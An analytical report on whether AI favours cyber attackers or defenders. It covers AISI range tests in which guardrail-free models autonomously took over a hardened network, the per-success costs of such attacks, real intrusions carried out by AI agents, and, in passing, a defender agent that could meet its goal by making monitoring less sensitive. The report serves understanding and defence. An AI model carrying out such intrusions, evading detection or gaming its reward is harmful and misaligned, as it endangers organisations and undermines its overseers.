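AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete it.

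OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt, although The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names it as the best model on The Last Ones in July. A high score against a weak network evidently does not guarantee success against a stronger one. But OpenAI's next two models took over Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI said both did original security research to get through, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

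| Range | Protection | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Antivirus, basic hardening | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life | Antivirus, basic hardening | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 |
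| Zero Energy | Stronger automated controls | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger automated controls | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger automated controls | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

For the Zero Energy test, AISI switched off the models' guardrails, the refusals and filters that stop a hosted model from helping with harmful requests, so a member of the public could not expect the same performance. A mistake in setting up the range also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as if they already had a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

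The range also lacked one standard protection, which did not work well with the simulation, and its software was missing patches from September 2026 onwards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. It is unclear whether this made the attack easier, because a small network has fewer ways in but also takes less time to search.

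Other limits of the tests may understate what the models can do. The models worked without human help, and a skilled person might have steered them past some obstacles. Larger budgets and better supporting software could also have improved the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for this range, but the models could do worse against a live defence.

No security team watched Zero Energy, and neither people nor AI responded to its alerts. This matters a great deal because the attacks took hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while Calder's fictional team contained its intruder within 115 minutes of the break-in. A team like that might have stopped every attack if its software had detected them. However, the test gave the models little reason to hurry or hide. Zero Energy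 therefore gives little support to the claim that attacks move too fast for people, though it strongly supports the claim that AI can carry out a difficult attack alone.

Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, the five hours were spent attacking a network and the five months building one. The comparison therefore does not show how much faster the model was than a human attacker.

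Tests by Irregular, a company that measures AI models' hacking abilities, come somewhat closer to answering the missing question. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 22 short challenges in three areas, including evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once in several attempts. That is a generous standard for evasion, since on a real network the first failure may alert the defender. On Irregular's longer attack scenarios, the model's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those results support AISI's finding, from different tests, of a large jump between the two models.

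### What a successful attack costs

Cheap attacks can shift the offence-defence balance even if each one is slow. The useful measure is the cost of a success, which includes the money an attacker wastes on failures:

*cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.*

AISI put the price of a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. If a model at that price succeeded in 6 attempts out of 10, each success would cost about $142. At 3 in 10 the cost would be $283, and at 1 in 10 it would be $850. Opus 4.6 itself had not completed The Last Ones when AISI compared it with Mythos Preview, so its cost per success could not be calculated. A run with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but the model got less far through the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

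Price matters more once two models are equally reliable. On narrow tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

It is not always clear whether the published cost of an attack includes failed attempts. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If AISI calculated this by dividing the cost of all ten attempts on Doing Life by the three successes, an average attempt cost about $12.60. If $42 is the cost of a successful run alone, and failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success.

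This problem does not arise on Zero Energy, because no completed run by the two successful models failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median costs of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The $50 that appeared in some reports was the cost of the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which makes a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely. Even at that rate, a success would cost about $215.

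A live defence would raise these costs by lowering the success rate. If a security team contained nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the cost per success would rise from $168 to $1,680. If it contained 99 out of 100, the cost would be $16,800. A large enough ransom could still justify those sums, but they cover only the use of the model. A criminal may also have to pay for the foothold and for people to choose victims and negotiate, and can lose the foothold if an attack on a real company fails.

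## Whether faster attacks defeat human responders

Faster attacks can defeat a defence in which people must judge, approve and carry out every step, but that doesn't mean only AI can stop them. Much of the delay comes after someone has recognised the intrusion, and an organisation can remove that delay by deciding in advance which machines and accounts its software may cut off. Marcus Hutchins made this argument at length in the MalwareTech essay in September 2026. His account of what slows defenders down has held up well, but his claim that attackers were hardly using AI has not.

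### What the industry timings measure

Warnings about speed often cite average breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) counts from an intruder's first access to their move onto another system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives these averages for criminal intrusions:

| Year | Average breakout time | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
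| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

CrowdStrike describes the latest change in breakout time as a 65 per cent increase in speed, which means the time fell by about 40 per cent. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, too little time for any security team to read an alert, agree on a response and act.

The 29-minute average excludes intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine, since they never broke out. The intruders it includes were probably faster than the rest. However, a few slow intrusions may have raised the average, in which case most breakouts took less than 29 minutes.

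An attack can start faster than anyone can respond and still leave people time to limit the damage. Some thieves don't need to move beyond the first computer they reach. In one 2025 case, a criminal group tricked an employee of an American law firm into giving it access to a workstation, and within four minutes it was trying to copy files out. A firewall blocked the first attempt, and the group switched to another route ten seconds later. But the copying went on for more than an hour, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who search customers' networks for intruders, noticed it before it finished.

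Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) measures a later stage of the attack, the time from the first compromise to confirmed data theft. In the cases that its Unit 42 team handled in 2025, the fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes in 2024. The median was two days, and 22 per cent of the thefts took less than an hour. Palo Alto Networks' announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases", which wrongly makes it sound like a record.

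The fourfold fall, from 285 minutes to 72, also makes the change look bigger than it was. The wording suggests that these are the times by which a quarter of the thefts had happened. If so, only a few cases in a hundred had to speed up to produce the fall. In 2024, 19 per cent of thefts took less than an hour, and the next 6 per cent were spread over almost four more hours. In 2025, 22 per cent took less than an hour, and the next 3 per cent came within another twelve minutes.

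Even at these speeds, a human team that reliably contained intruders within an hour of their arrival would have been in time to stop 78 per cent of the 2025 thefts. Unit 42's figures also exclude intrusions that in-house staff stopped by themselves, because it sees only the cases serious enough for the victim to call for help.

### Whether AI explains the acceleration

Hutchins points out that breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. CrowdStrike's series contains only one fall from before that date, from 98 minutes to 84, and it is the smallest of the four. With only one earlier fall for comparison, the series does little to show whether AI caused the later ones.

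*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that Hutchins uses too late a start date, because programmers could try GitHub's AI coding assistant from June 2021 and anyone could sign up for GPT-3 that November. But the post offers no evidence that criminals used either tool to work faster.

CrowdStrike's own report gives Hutchins better support. According to the report, intrusions that people ran by hand kept rising in 2025, and attackers had "evidently not adopted" lightly supervised AI agents at scale. Agents therefore cannot explain much of the fall to 29 minutes, although scripts that attackers wrote with AI may have contributed. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) nevertheless introduced the 29-minute figure with the words "As AI accelerated attacks".

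The release also highlights an 89 per cent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, and a group can use AI to write its emails without breaking out any sooner. The blog accuses Hutchins of accepting CrowdStrike's breakout times while dismissing the 89 per cent figure, even though both come from the same unpublished data. The blog is right that outsiders can check neither, but Hutchins can consistently accept a measured time and doubt the vendor's explanation for it.

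### Worms outran people long before AI

Worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine with nobody directing them. Hutchins, who became known for stopping the WannaCry worm, uses their history to show that attacks faster than any human response have long existed.

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm that infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. The internet was small then, and later worms spread much faster. In 2003, the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become more than 130,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer reached almost every vulnerable system within ten minutes. WannaCry, in 2017, combined this kind of spread with ransomware. It reached somewhere between 3 million and 16 million computers but encrypted only about 200,000.

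Past attacks give little reason to expect that people can react in time. Slammer finished spreading before most organisations could have met to discuss it. WannaCry encrypted relatively few machines because Hutchins triggered its kill switch, a mechanism in the worm that stopped it from encrypting files, but defenders cannot count on the next attack having one. Machines without the flaw that Slammer used were safe however fast it spread. Hutchins draws the same lesson for AI, that defenders should rely on prevention where reaction is too slow.

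A worm repeats the same process after infecting each machine, but in the attacks that worry officials now, a ransomware gang or a spy has to find a way to the valuable systems in one particular network. People have mostly done that work by hand. Hutchins thinks attackers could have automated it years ago with an ordinary script, because the routes through different networks are so alike, but didn't bother because they were already winning. If he is right, a defence that is only slightly faster than human attackers is fragile, because it would give them a reason to automate.

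### Where the minutes go

Suppose an organisation takes 5 minutes to triage an alert, 15 to decide what to do and 30 to contain the attacker (these times are illustrative), and the attacker breaks out in 29 minutes. Suppose too that the alert goes off as soon as the attacker gets in, which is generous to the defender.

| Response | Triage | Decision | Containment | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
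| People do everything | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 min | 21 min late |
| AI does triage instantly | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 min | 16 min late |
| Triage and decision are both instant | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 min | 1 min late |
| Software isolates the machine and account at once, with authority given in advance | After isolation | Made beforehand | 1 | 1 min | 28 min early |

Perfect AI triage would save only five minutes, a tenth of the delay. Removing the decision time as well would still leave responders slightly too slow. MalwareTech similarly argues that a human attacker could outrun an AI system that reaches a verdict in milliseconds if people then take 30 minutes to clean up.

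In the last row, people still investigate and may still need 50 minutes or longer, but the intruder has no connection to the network while they do. They can restore the connection if the alarm was false.

The outcome in this example depends on the breakout time. The all-human team would have been two minutes late against the 2024 average of 48 minutes, while the team with AI triage would have been three minutes early. AI triage therefore helps a defender who would otherwise lose narrowly, and Hutchins accepts that any faster triage lowers attackers' success rate as long as it stays accurate. Even isolation after one minute would be too late against the 27-second record. Only software that acts within seconds could beat that time, and it would need an alert to act on.

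Hutchins also argues that language models are a poor choice where seconds matter, because they are slower than ordinary code. He puts their speed at 30 to 400 tokens a second, and estimates that triaging attack data as long as his essay would take between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. The upper figure is probably too high for reading alone, since models read much faster than they write, though a model that reasons at length before answering has to write out that reasoning. Even four and a half minutes would be a great improvement for a company like Calder, whose analyst took 25 minutes. Attackers who use language models face the same delays, which is one reason to expect AI agents to move through a network more like quick people than like Slammer.

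It is harder to establish whether most of the delay in real organisations falls after the alert. Hutchins relies on experience and gives no measurements. Palo Alto Networks supports him in part, reporting that containment often stalls because nobody is sure who is responsible for the decision or because someone has to check the alert by hand. But it also found that many teams were slow to notice the attack, because staff had to piece together evidence from logs scattered across separate systems while the intruder moved. In the breach that David Kennedy described, the victim took about four and a half hours to notice anything. Authority to isolate a machine does not help until someone notices the attack, so Hutchins's diagnosis fits organisations with good monitoring better than those without it.

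People who disagree with Hutchins about AI often want the same change to incident response. In *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, Sivesind (2026) quotes Sean Malone, head of security at the vendor BeyondTrust, who warns that there is no time for "handoffs, ticket queues" when data can leave in about an hour. Malone recommends rehearsing and automating the first 30 minutes of the response. Slowik, a speaker at a London trade conference, went further and argued that processes with a human in the loop "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. That criticism is fair for processes that stop and wait for a person, but not for those in which people write the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards.

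### Rules and barriers that need no AI

Hutchins recommends a fixed rule for responding automatically. When monitoring software detects an attempt to steal the passwords stored on a machine, it disconnects the machine from the network and the internet and locks the account involved. Employees almost never set off this alert by accident, so acting before anyone has reviewed it does little harm. Nearly every product that monitors individual machines can already do this, according to MalwareTech, but many organisations send the alert to an analyst instead because they fear interrupting work.

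Whether that fear is reasonable depends on the machine. Suppose that wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $1,000 in lost work, and that missing a real intruder costs $500,000, the median ransom payment in Unit 42's 2025 cases. Isolating the laptop after every alert is worthwhile if more than about one alert in 500 is real. For a server that takes customers' orders, a false alarm might cost $50,000, so more than about one alert in eleven would have to be real. Calder could sensibly apply the rule to its office laptops but hesitate over its booking server, where its intruder came in.

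Hutchins ranks prevention above even the fastest response. An organisation can store login secrets where an intruder who controls the machine cannot read them, and give each machine's administrator account a different password. It can also block unnecessary connections between ordinary machines and keep its most powerful accounts off machines that an attacker might reach. These measures slow an attacker down or stop the attack altogether, because even a fast intruder cannot use a password that is not there. Hutchins advises organisations to test their defences by giving a red team a workstation or an employee's login and checking whether it can reach anything important.

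There is good evidence that such measures would stop many attacks. Unit 42 found that preventable gaps, such as faulty settings or unprotected machines, materially helped the attacker in more than 90 per cent of its 2025 incidents. But the same figure shows that organisations rarely close those gaps, even though the advice to do so is old. Hutchins acknowledges that executives see the work as slow, expensive and disruptive. An organisation that has put off this work for ten years may find it easier to buy an AI product than to rebuild its network, even if rebuilding would protect it better.

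Fixed rules also depend on attacks looking different from normal activity. In 2025, 82 per cent of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malicious software. The intruders used real accounts and ordinary administrative tools, so each action could pass for an employee's. A rule strict enough to catch them might also lock out staff. Rules cannot work on machines that nobody monitors, either. In one mid-2025 intrusion, a criminal group copied the victim's database of accounts within three hours and touched only one monitored machine. Judging whether a series of ordinary actions amounts to an attack takes more than a fixed rule, and AI may help with that.

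### What adaptable attackers change

When a network differs from what an attacker expected, a worm fails because it can only follow its author's instructions, but an AI agent can try another approach. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an attacker who used agents to compromise at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took medical records from at least one. An agent blocked by one network's controls changed its approach 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes, it had taken login credentials for five accounts from the server that manages access to the whole network.

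That is fast, but people can do it too. The criminals who attacked the American law firm changed course ten seconds after the firewall blocked them. The agents' advantage is that they can attack each victim without a skilled person at the keyboard, which affects the number of attacks more than the speed of each one.

Single barriers are less dependable against adaptable attackers, because an agent that meets one will keep trying other routes with little effort. Isolation works better, because once defenders cut off the machine an agent is working from and lock the accounts it has taken, it can't try again unless it has a second foothold.

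Hutchins's claims about how attackers use AI have not held up well. He wrote in September that most attackers were not adopting generative AI and that AI-automated attacks were "extremely rare". He argued that criminals buy ready-made services from one another that are cheaper and better than anything they could build with AI. His example of hype was PromptLock, which the press called the first AI-powered ransomware but was a university research project. But flyingpenguin points out that he left out the espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported ten months earlier. He also left out an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI models to break into at least fourteen companies. Researchers had already published the full session logs from that case.

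*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, said AI agents were completing whole intrusions in minutes and that the company had tracked 26 in 30 days. It is unclear whether the 26 were intrusions or attackers. In October CrowdStrike described four more attackers, all of whom used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. CrowdStrike could identify the agents because the attackers had left their tools exposed online.

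Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* that by December George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, was saying that almost half of the attacks the company tracks were AI-assisted. "AI-assisted" may cover a criminal who asks a chatbot to improve an email, so fully automated attacks could still be a small minority. CrowdStrike also profits from alarm about AI-assisted attacks. But even if the true share were only a quarter, it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers see little use for AI.

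Hutchins's argument about cost has held up no better. From AISI's test of Mythos Preview, he calculated that each successful takeover of an undefended network would cost $8,000 to $42,000, and concluded that criminals could hire people for less. Within months, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over a better-protected network at a median cost of $168. That test had no live defenders and no guardrails, but the gap is still too large for his conclusion to hold as he wrote it.

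None of this shows that only AI can respond in time. The attack that Unit 42 investigated in September took just under ten hours. Sam Rubin, who runs Unit 42, cited it as evidence that organisations are "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly", according to CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. Yet the slow, all-human team in the worked example could have contained an intruder in less than a tenth of that time, if an alert had reached it. That team would be too slow to stop attacks that finish in minutes, and so would AI that has to wait for the team's approval.

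Rubin's colleagues disagree about the remedy. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Richard Emerson predicts that autonomous attacks will eventually outpace "human defenders alone" and concludes that defenders must use AI to counter them. Andy Piazza, the team's senior director of threat intelligence, sees no need yet to redesign defences, because attackers are applying AI to methods that defenders already know how to stop. He would put more weight on prevention. Emerson's forecast is plausible, but his conclusion overlooks fixed rules, which are also faster than humans. His case for AI is strongest for intrusions that no rule can detect.

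Piazza worries instead that security teams could not absorb a large rise in the number of alerts. People may then lose even if no single attack gets faster. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert can handle twelve an hour. If fifteen arrive each hour, the queue grows by three an hour, and by the end of an eight-hour shift a new alert waits two hours before anyone opens it. That delay gives the attacker much longer than the five minutes triage takes. Hutchins's remedy would shorten the queue, since barriers stop some attacks before they raise an alert and rules deal with the obvious alerts, but the remaining alerts would be the ambiguous ones, which take analysts longest.

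## Why automation may help attackers more than defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC official who thinks defenders cannot yet rely on AI agents, argues that attackers can get more out of AI than defenders can, even though both can often use the same models, because the two sides do different kinds of work. His September 2026 NCSC blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical while "all defensive problems are political problems".

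An attacker's questions, such as whether they have an exploit for a particular flaw, have technical answers. At Calder Freight, the analyst who wants to disconnect the booking server in the middle of the night has to persuade a manager to stop taking orders. That is a political problem in Flake's sense, because it depends on who bears the loss and who has the authority to accept it. A better model could estimate how likely a break-in is, but it could not determine how much the company should be willing to lose.

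Chismon mainly argues that attackers can tell more clearly than defenders whether an action worked, and that mistakes do them less harm. Other analysts add that attackers need only one way in and can adopt new tools without anyone's permission.

### One way in, but many steps

Suppose each of Calder's sixty servers has a 2 per cent chance of having a flaw an outsider can exploit. The chance that at least one server does is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 per cent. If Calder halves the risk on every server, the chance falls only to 45 per cent. The National Academies think AI agents may increase this long-standing advantage for attackers, because agents can probe more machines and test rare cases.

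After getting in, though, an attacker still has to avoid being noticed at each later step. The simulated attack in AISI's test The Last Ones took 32 steps. If a defender had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only 3.4 per cent of the time (0.9^32). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise points out that an intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a monitor for unusual behaviour, and that a mistake at any of them can end the attack.

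This calculation makes assumptions that favour defenders. It treats each step as a fresh chance of detection, but an intruder using a real employee's account may look normal at every step. It also assumes that somebody acts on the alert. Some attacks have hardly any steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information directly from a website's server, with few further defences in the way.

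AI also lets attackers try more often. If each attempt has a 3.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. But most of those attempts would raise an alarm, and a defender who closes the way in after the first alarm may prevent the remaining attempts.

Lohn seems to have become more worried during 2025 that automation could favour attackers. In May, his *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) called layered defences promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. In December, a month after Anthropic described the espionage campaign run largely by Claude, he warned that adaptive attackers working at scale could break such defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Which view is right depends largely on whether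 the attacker or the defender learns more from a failed attempt. If an agent finds out which layer stopped it and the defender notices nothing, extra layers only delay it. If the defender notices and changes the network, the agent may have to start again.

### Knowing when something has worked

Attackers often know at once whether a step has worked. Martin reports two examples from Chismon, an exploit that works and malware that "calls home" by contacting its operator. An AI agent can use such a signal to work unsupervised, changing its approach after each failure until the signal appears. Developers can also more easily train models on tasks with clear signals, because a program rather than a person can mark thousands of practice attempts.

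Defenders often have no such signal of success. If an agent at Calder blocks a connection and nothing more happens, it may have stopped an intruder or a legitimate customer. A quiet month could mean that nobody attacked, that the defences held or that an intruder went undetected. If Calder rewarded the agent for reducing alerts, the agent could succeed by making the monitoring less sensitive.

Some defensive work does have clear signals of success. After an agent writes a patch, a program can rerun the exploit to see whether it still works, then run the software's usual tests. An organisation can also have AI agents attack its own network and count the ways in. The strongest signal is a computer-checkable mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and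 colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took specialists tens of years of combined labour. Automating that labour may be one of the best uses of AI in defence.

Attackers don't always get a clear signal either. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year cannot easily tell whether the defenders have noticed and are quietly watching.

The imbalance therefore depends on the task. It is small when a software maker looks for flaws, because the maker can test a suspected flaw the same way an attacker can. It is much larger when a security team has to judge whether an alert is real, or whether it has removed an intruder completely. So Chismon's argument is stronger for the race that starts once an attacker gains a foothold than for the race to patch flaws.

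### The price of a mistake

An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again. Defenders work on the live systems they protect, where a faulty patch can cut off remote staff and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

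An unreliable model can be useful for attack long before it is fit for defence. Suppose an attacker's agent and a defender's agent each take 1,000 actions. If the attacker's succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it has ten successes, and its owner can ignore most of the failures. If the defender's is right 99 per cent of the time, it still makes ten mistakes, any of which might stop Calder taking orders. Lohn thinks AI developers add to the attacker's advantage, because they get more credit for showing that a model can do something new than for making it do simple jobs without errors. Much of defence consists of simple jobs, such as adjusting settings and checking alerts.

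However, a failed attack can expose the attacker's tools and servers to defenders, who share what they find. It can also use up a zero-day, because a defender who spots the attack can report the flaw to the software's maker. Lohn expects AI to reduce these setbacks by helping attackers replace exposed tools and regain lost access more quickly.

Mistakes can spoil a successful attack too. The JadePuffer agent never stored the key to the records it had encrypted, so if its operator wanted a ransom, they had no key to offer in return. Mistakes are riskier for governments than for criminals, because an agent that damages the wrong system could provoke retaliation.

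Defenders can also make their own mistakes less harmful. Calder can quickly reconnect a laptop that an agent has isolated by mistake, but it may not be able to recover one that the agent has wiped. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and the NCSC offers criteria for deciding which actions to automate, including whether they can be reversed. These approaches leave the riskiest decisions to people, so they reduce the attacker's advantage but don't remove it.

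The NCSC is nevertheless building its Cyber Shield agents. The Record reports that the agency has warned that attackers with AI can already do weeks of reconnaissance and searching for flaws in minutes. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on the problem.

### Permission to use new tools

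A criminal can download an AI agent and use it the next day, but before using one for defence, Calder has to find the money, check the supplier, test the product and agree who pays if the agent shuts down the wrong server.

According to the National Academies, AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws, write exploits and deceive staff. Checking and responding to alerts is harder to streamline because it involves several teams and has to fit around systems that are already running. For the same reasons, organisations are slow to install even ready-made fixes. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals.

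However, defenders have the advantage of numbers. Almost every organisation needs protection, which creates a large market for security products. Once a supplier has tested an improvement, thousands of customers may receive it in the next update. Attackers cannot share their tools as freely because, as Lohn points out, defenders read the same forums and study what they find there.

Some attackers have bureaucracies of their own. An intelligence agency must convince superiors and consider diplomatic consequences. Lohn suggests such an agency might want an agent to be even more reliable than human experts before trusting it with a sensitive attack.

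An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that AI makes the least difference when states attack large, well-funded organisations. These organisations have more data, which tends to improve the performance of AI models. The analysis relies on evidence up to early 2025, before the espionage campaign that used Claude. Most of that campaign's targets seem to have resisted, which fits the argument. If the argument is right, slow adoption matters most for companies like Calder.

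### The defender's home ground

By a common rule of thumb, an attacking army needs three soldiers for every defender, because the defenders can fortify the ground. Lohn thinks defenders may have an even greater advantage on computer networks, which they build themselves. Calder, for example, decides which machines can connect to each other and which accounts can open the payroll. It can also change those connections during an attack, so that the intruder can no longer reach other machines from the one they broke into.

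Defenders can also slow down risky activity. Calder could lock an account after several wrong passwords, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts large numbers of files. Ordinary staff would rarely notice these limits, but they would delay an agent that works in seconds.

Many defenders know their own systems poorly, even though they can record what enters and runs on their networks without having to hide. This access should give them another advantage over attackers. Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said his staff put in the time to know a network better than the people who had designed and secured it. AI could help defenders catch up because it can read far more logs than people can, but it could also help attackers study unfamiliar networks just as patiently.

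Lohn expected defenders to have better computing resources too. They can run large models on powerful machines next to their data, while an intruder has to use a small model or risk detection by sending data out. This advantage now looks smaller than it did in 2025. Attackers have run long intrusions with hosted models, and the attacker in Unit 42's September case used the victim's own AI services. Lohn's point still holds for work that involves a lot of data. For example, an intruder can hardly search a gigabyte of private software for flaws without being noticed, while its owner can do so easily.

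Software makers also have the source code, the text that programmers write. Attackers often have only the finished program, which is much harder to understand. But attackers can read the source code of open-source software too, and Guo and colleagues expect AI to help them work out how finished programs behave without the source code. Even when the source code helps the maker of the booking software find a flaw, Calder still has to wait for the patch.

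Traps may be defenders' most useful advantage against AI agents. A defender can plant a fake password or a decoy server that no employee has any reason to touch. Anyone who uses it is almost certainly an intruder, so the trap gives defenders a clear sign of an attack, which they usually lack. It can also mislead an attacking agent, which may treat the fake password as a success and waste time on it. Guo and colleagues expect defenders to use more AI systems as decoys, and mention a company whose chatbot imitates a grandmother to keep telephone fraudsters talking. Capable agents may learn to recognise traps, but checking for them still takes time.

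### Where analysts think the balance lies

Guo and colleagues studied what frontier AI adds to existing threats, which they call its marginal risk. They divided attacks and defences into stages and rated AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. In spring 2025, they found that most AI-driven attacks on computer systems were still confined to research, while AI-assisted deception of people was already widespread. AI was helping defenders test systems and detect attacks, but the researchers found no work on using it to install fixes, which is one of the slowest parts of defence.

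They concluded that attackers would probably gain more in the short term, partly because defensive tools also help attackers. Software that finds flaws for a company can also find them for a thief. This is weak evidence of an advantage by itself, because a company can likewise use an attacker's tool to test its own network. The shared tools favour attackers only if attackers can act on the results sooner.

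Some of their ratings are also out of date. The best models they considered rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges, but a year later Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert-level tasks.

The National Academies reached the same short-term judgement in 2026, based on expert opinion rather than measurement. They also explained more fully how the balance might shift towards defenders. Many organisations test and review their defences only at intervals. AI could let them look for flaws, install patches and watch for intruders continuously, using one up-to-date picture of the whole network. An attacker would struggle to match this, because the picture depends on access to the defender's own systems. But continuous defence would require investment and better incentives, and the National Academies do not say when defenders might gain the advantage.

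Lohn collected nine arguments that favour attackers, nine that favour defenders and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each. This produced 44 expected effects, some favouring attackers and others defenders. He did not try to weigh them against one another or conclude which side would benefit more, so counting them would not show the overall balance.

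He also thinks the question is too broad to have one answer. Suppose AI makes all security and hacking work 80 per cent cheaper. A company that spent $1 million a year on defence saves $800,000. A criminal who spent $50,000 on each attack saves only $40,000 per attack, but can now launch five attacks for what one used to cost.

Lohn says that for defenders to gain the advantage, AI would have to do their routine work reliably, and they would have to keep up with the discovery of new flaws. Small organisations might then benefit most, because expert-level AI could give them protection that only large companies can afford today. They might become harder to attack than large companies, since they have fewer machines to protect.

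Cost could keep defenders from benefiting as much from automation as attackers do. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more work and respond in real time. It lists the growing cost of running frontier models among the reasons this might change. A defender has to pay for monitoring all year, while an attacker pays only during an attack. If a model cost 50 cents per alert, a company with 1,000 alerts a day would spend about $180,000 a year. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network at a median cost of $168.

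*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that large American technology firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, and found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional ones. This is encouraging for defenders, but the firms had a head start. The result also concerns finding and fixing flaws, where defenders have the clearest signals, so it does not show that AI helps them as much against an intruder already inside their systems.

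### Twenty-three matches between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence by having AI agents compete in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. In each match, two teams received identical machines containing flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one agent attacking and another defending, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only its target's address. Teams lost points when their services went down.

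With two teams in each match, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence:

| Measure of success | Teams | Rate | Difference from the break-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | Significant (p = 0.019) |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed up | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | Not significant (p = 0.81) |
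| Defender patched a flaw, services stayed up and nobody broke in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. On the loosest measure, defenders did better than attackers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When defenders also had to keep their services running, they no longer did better.

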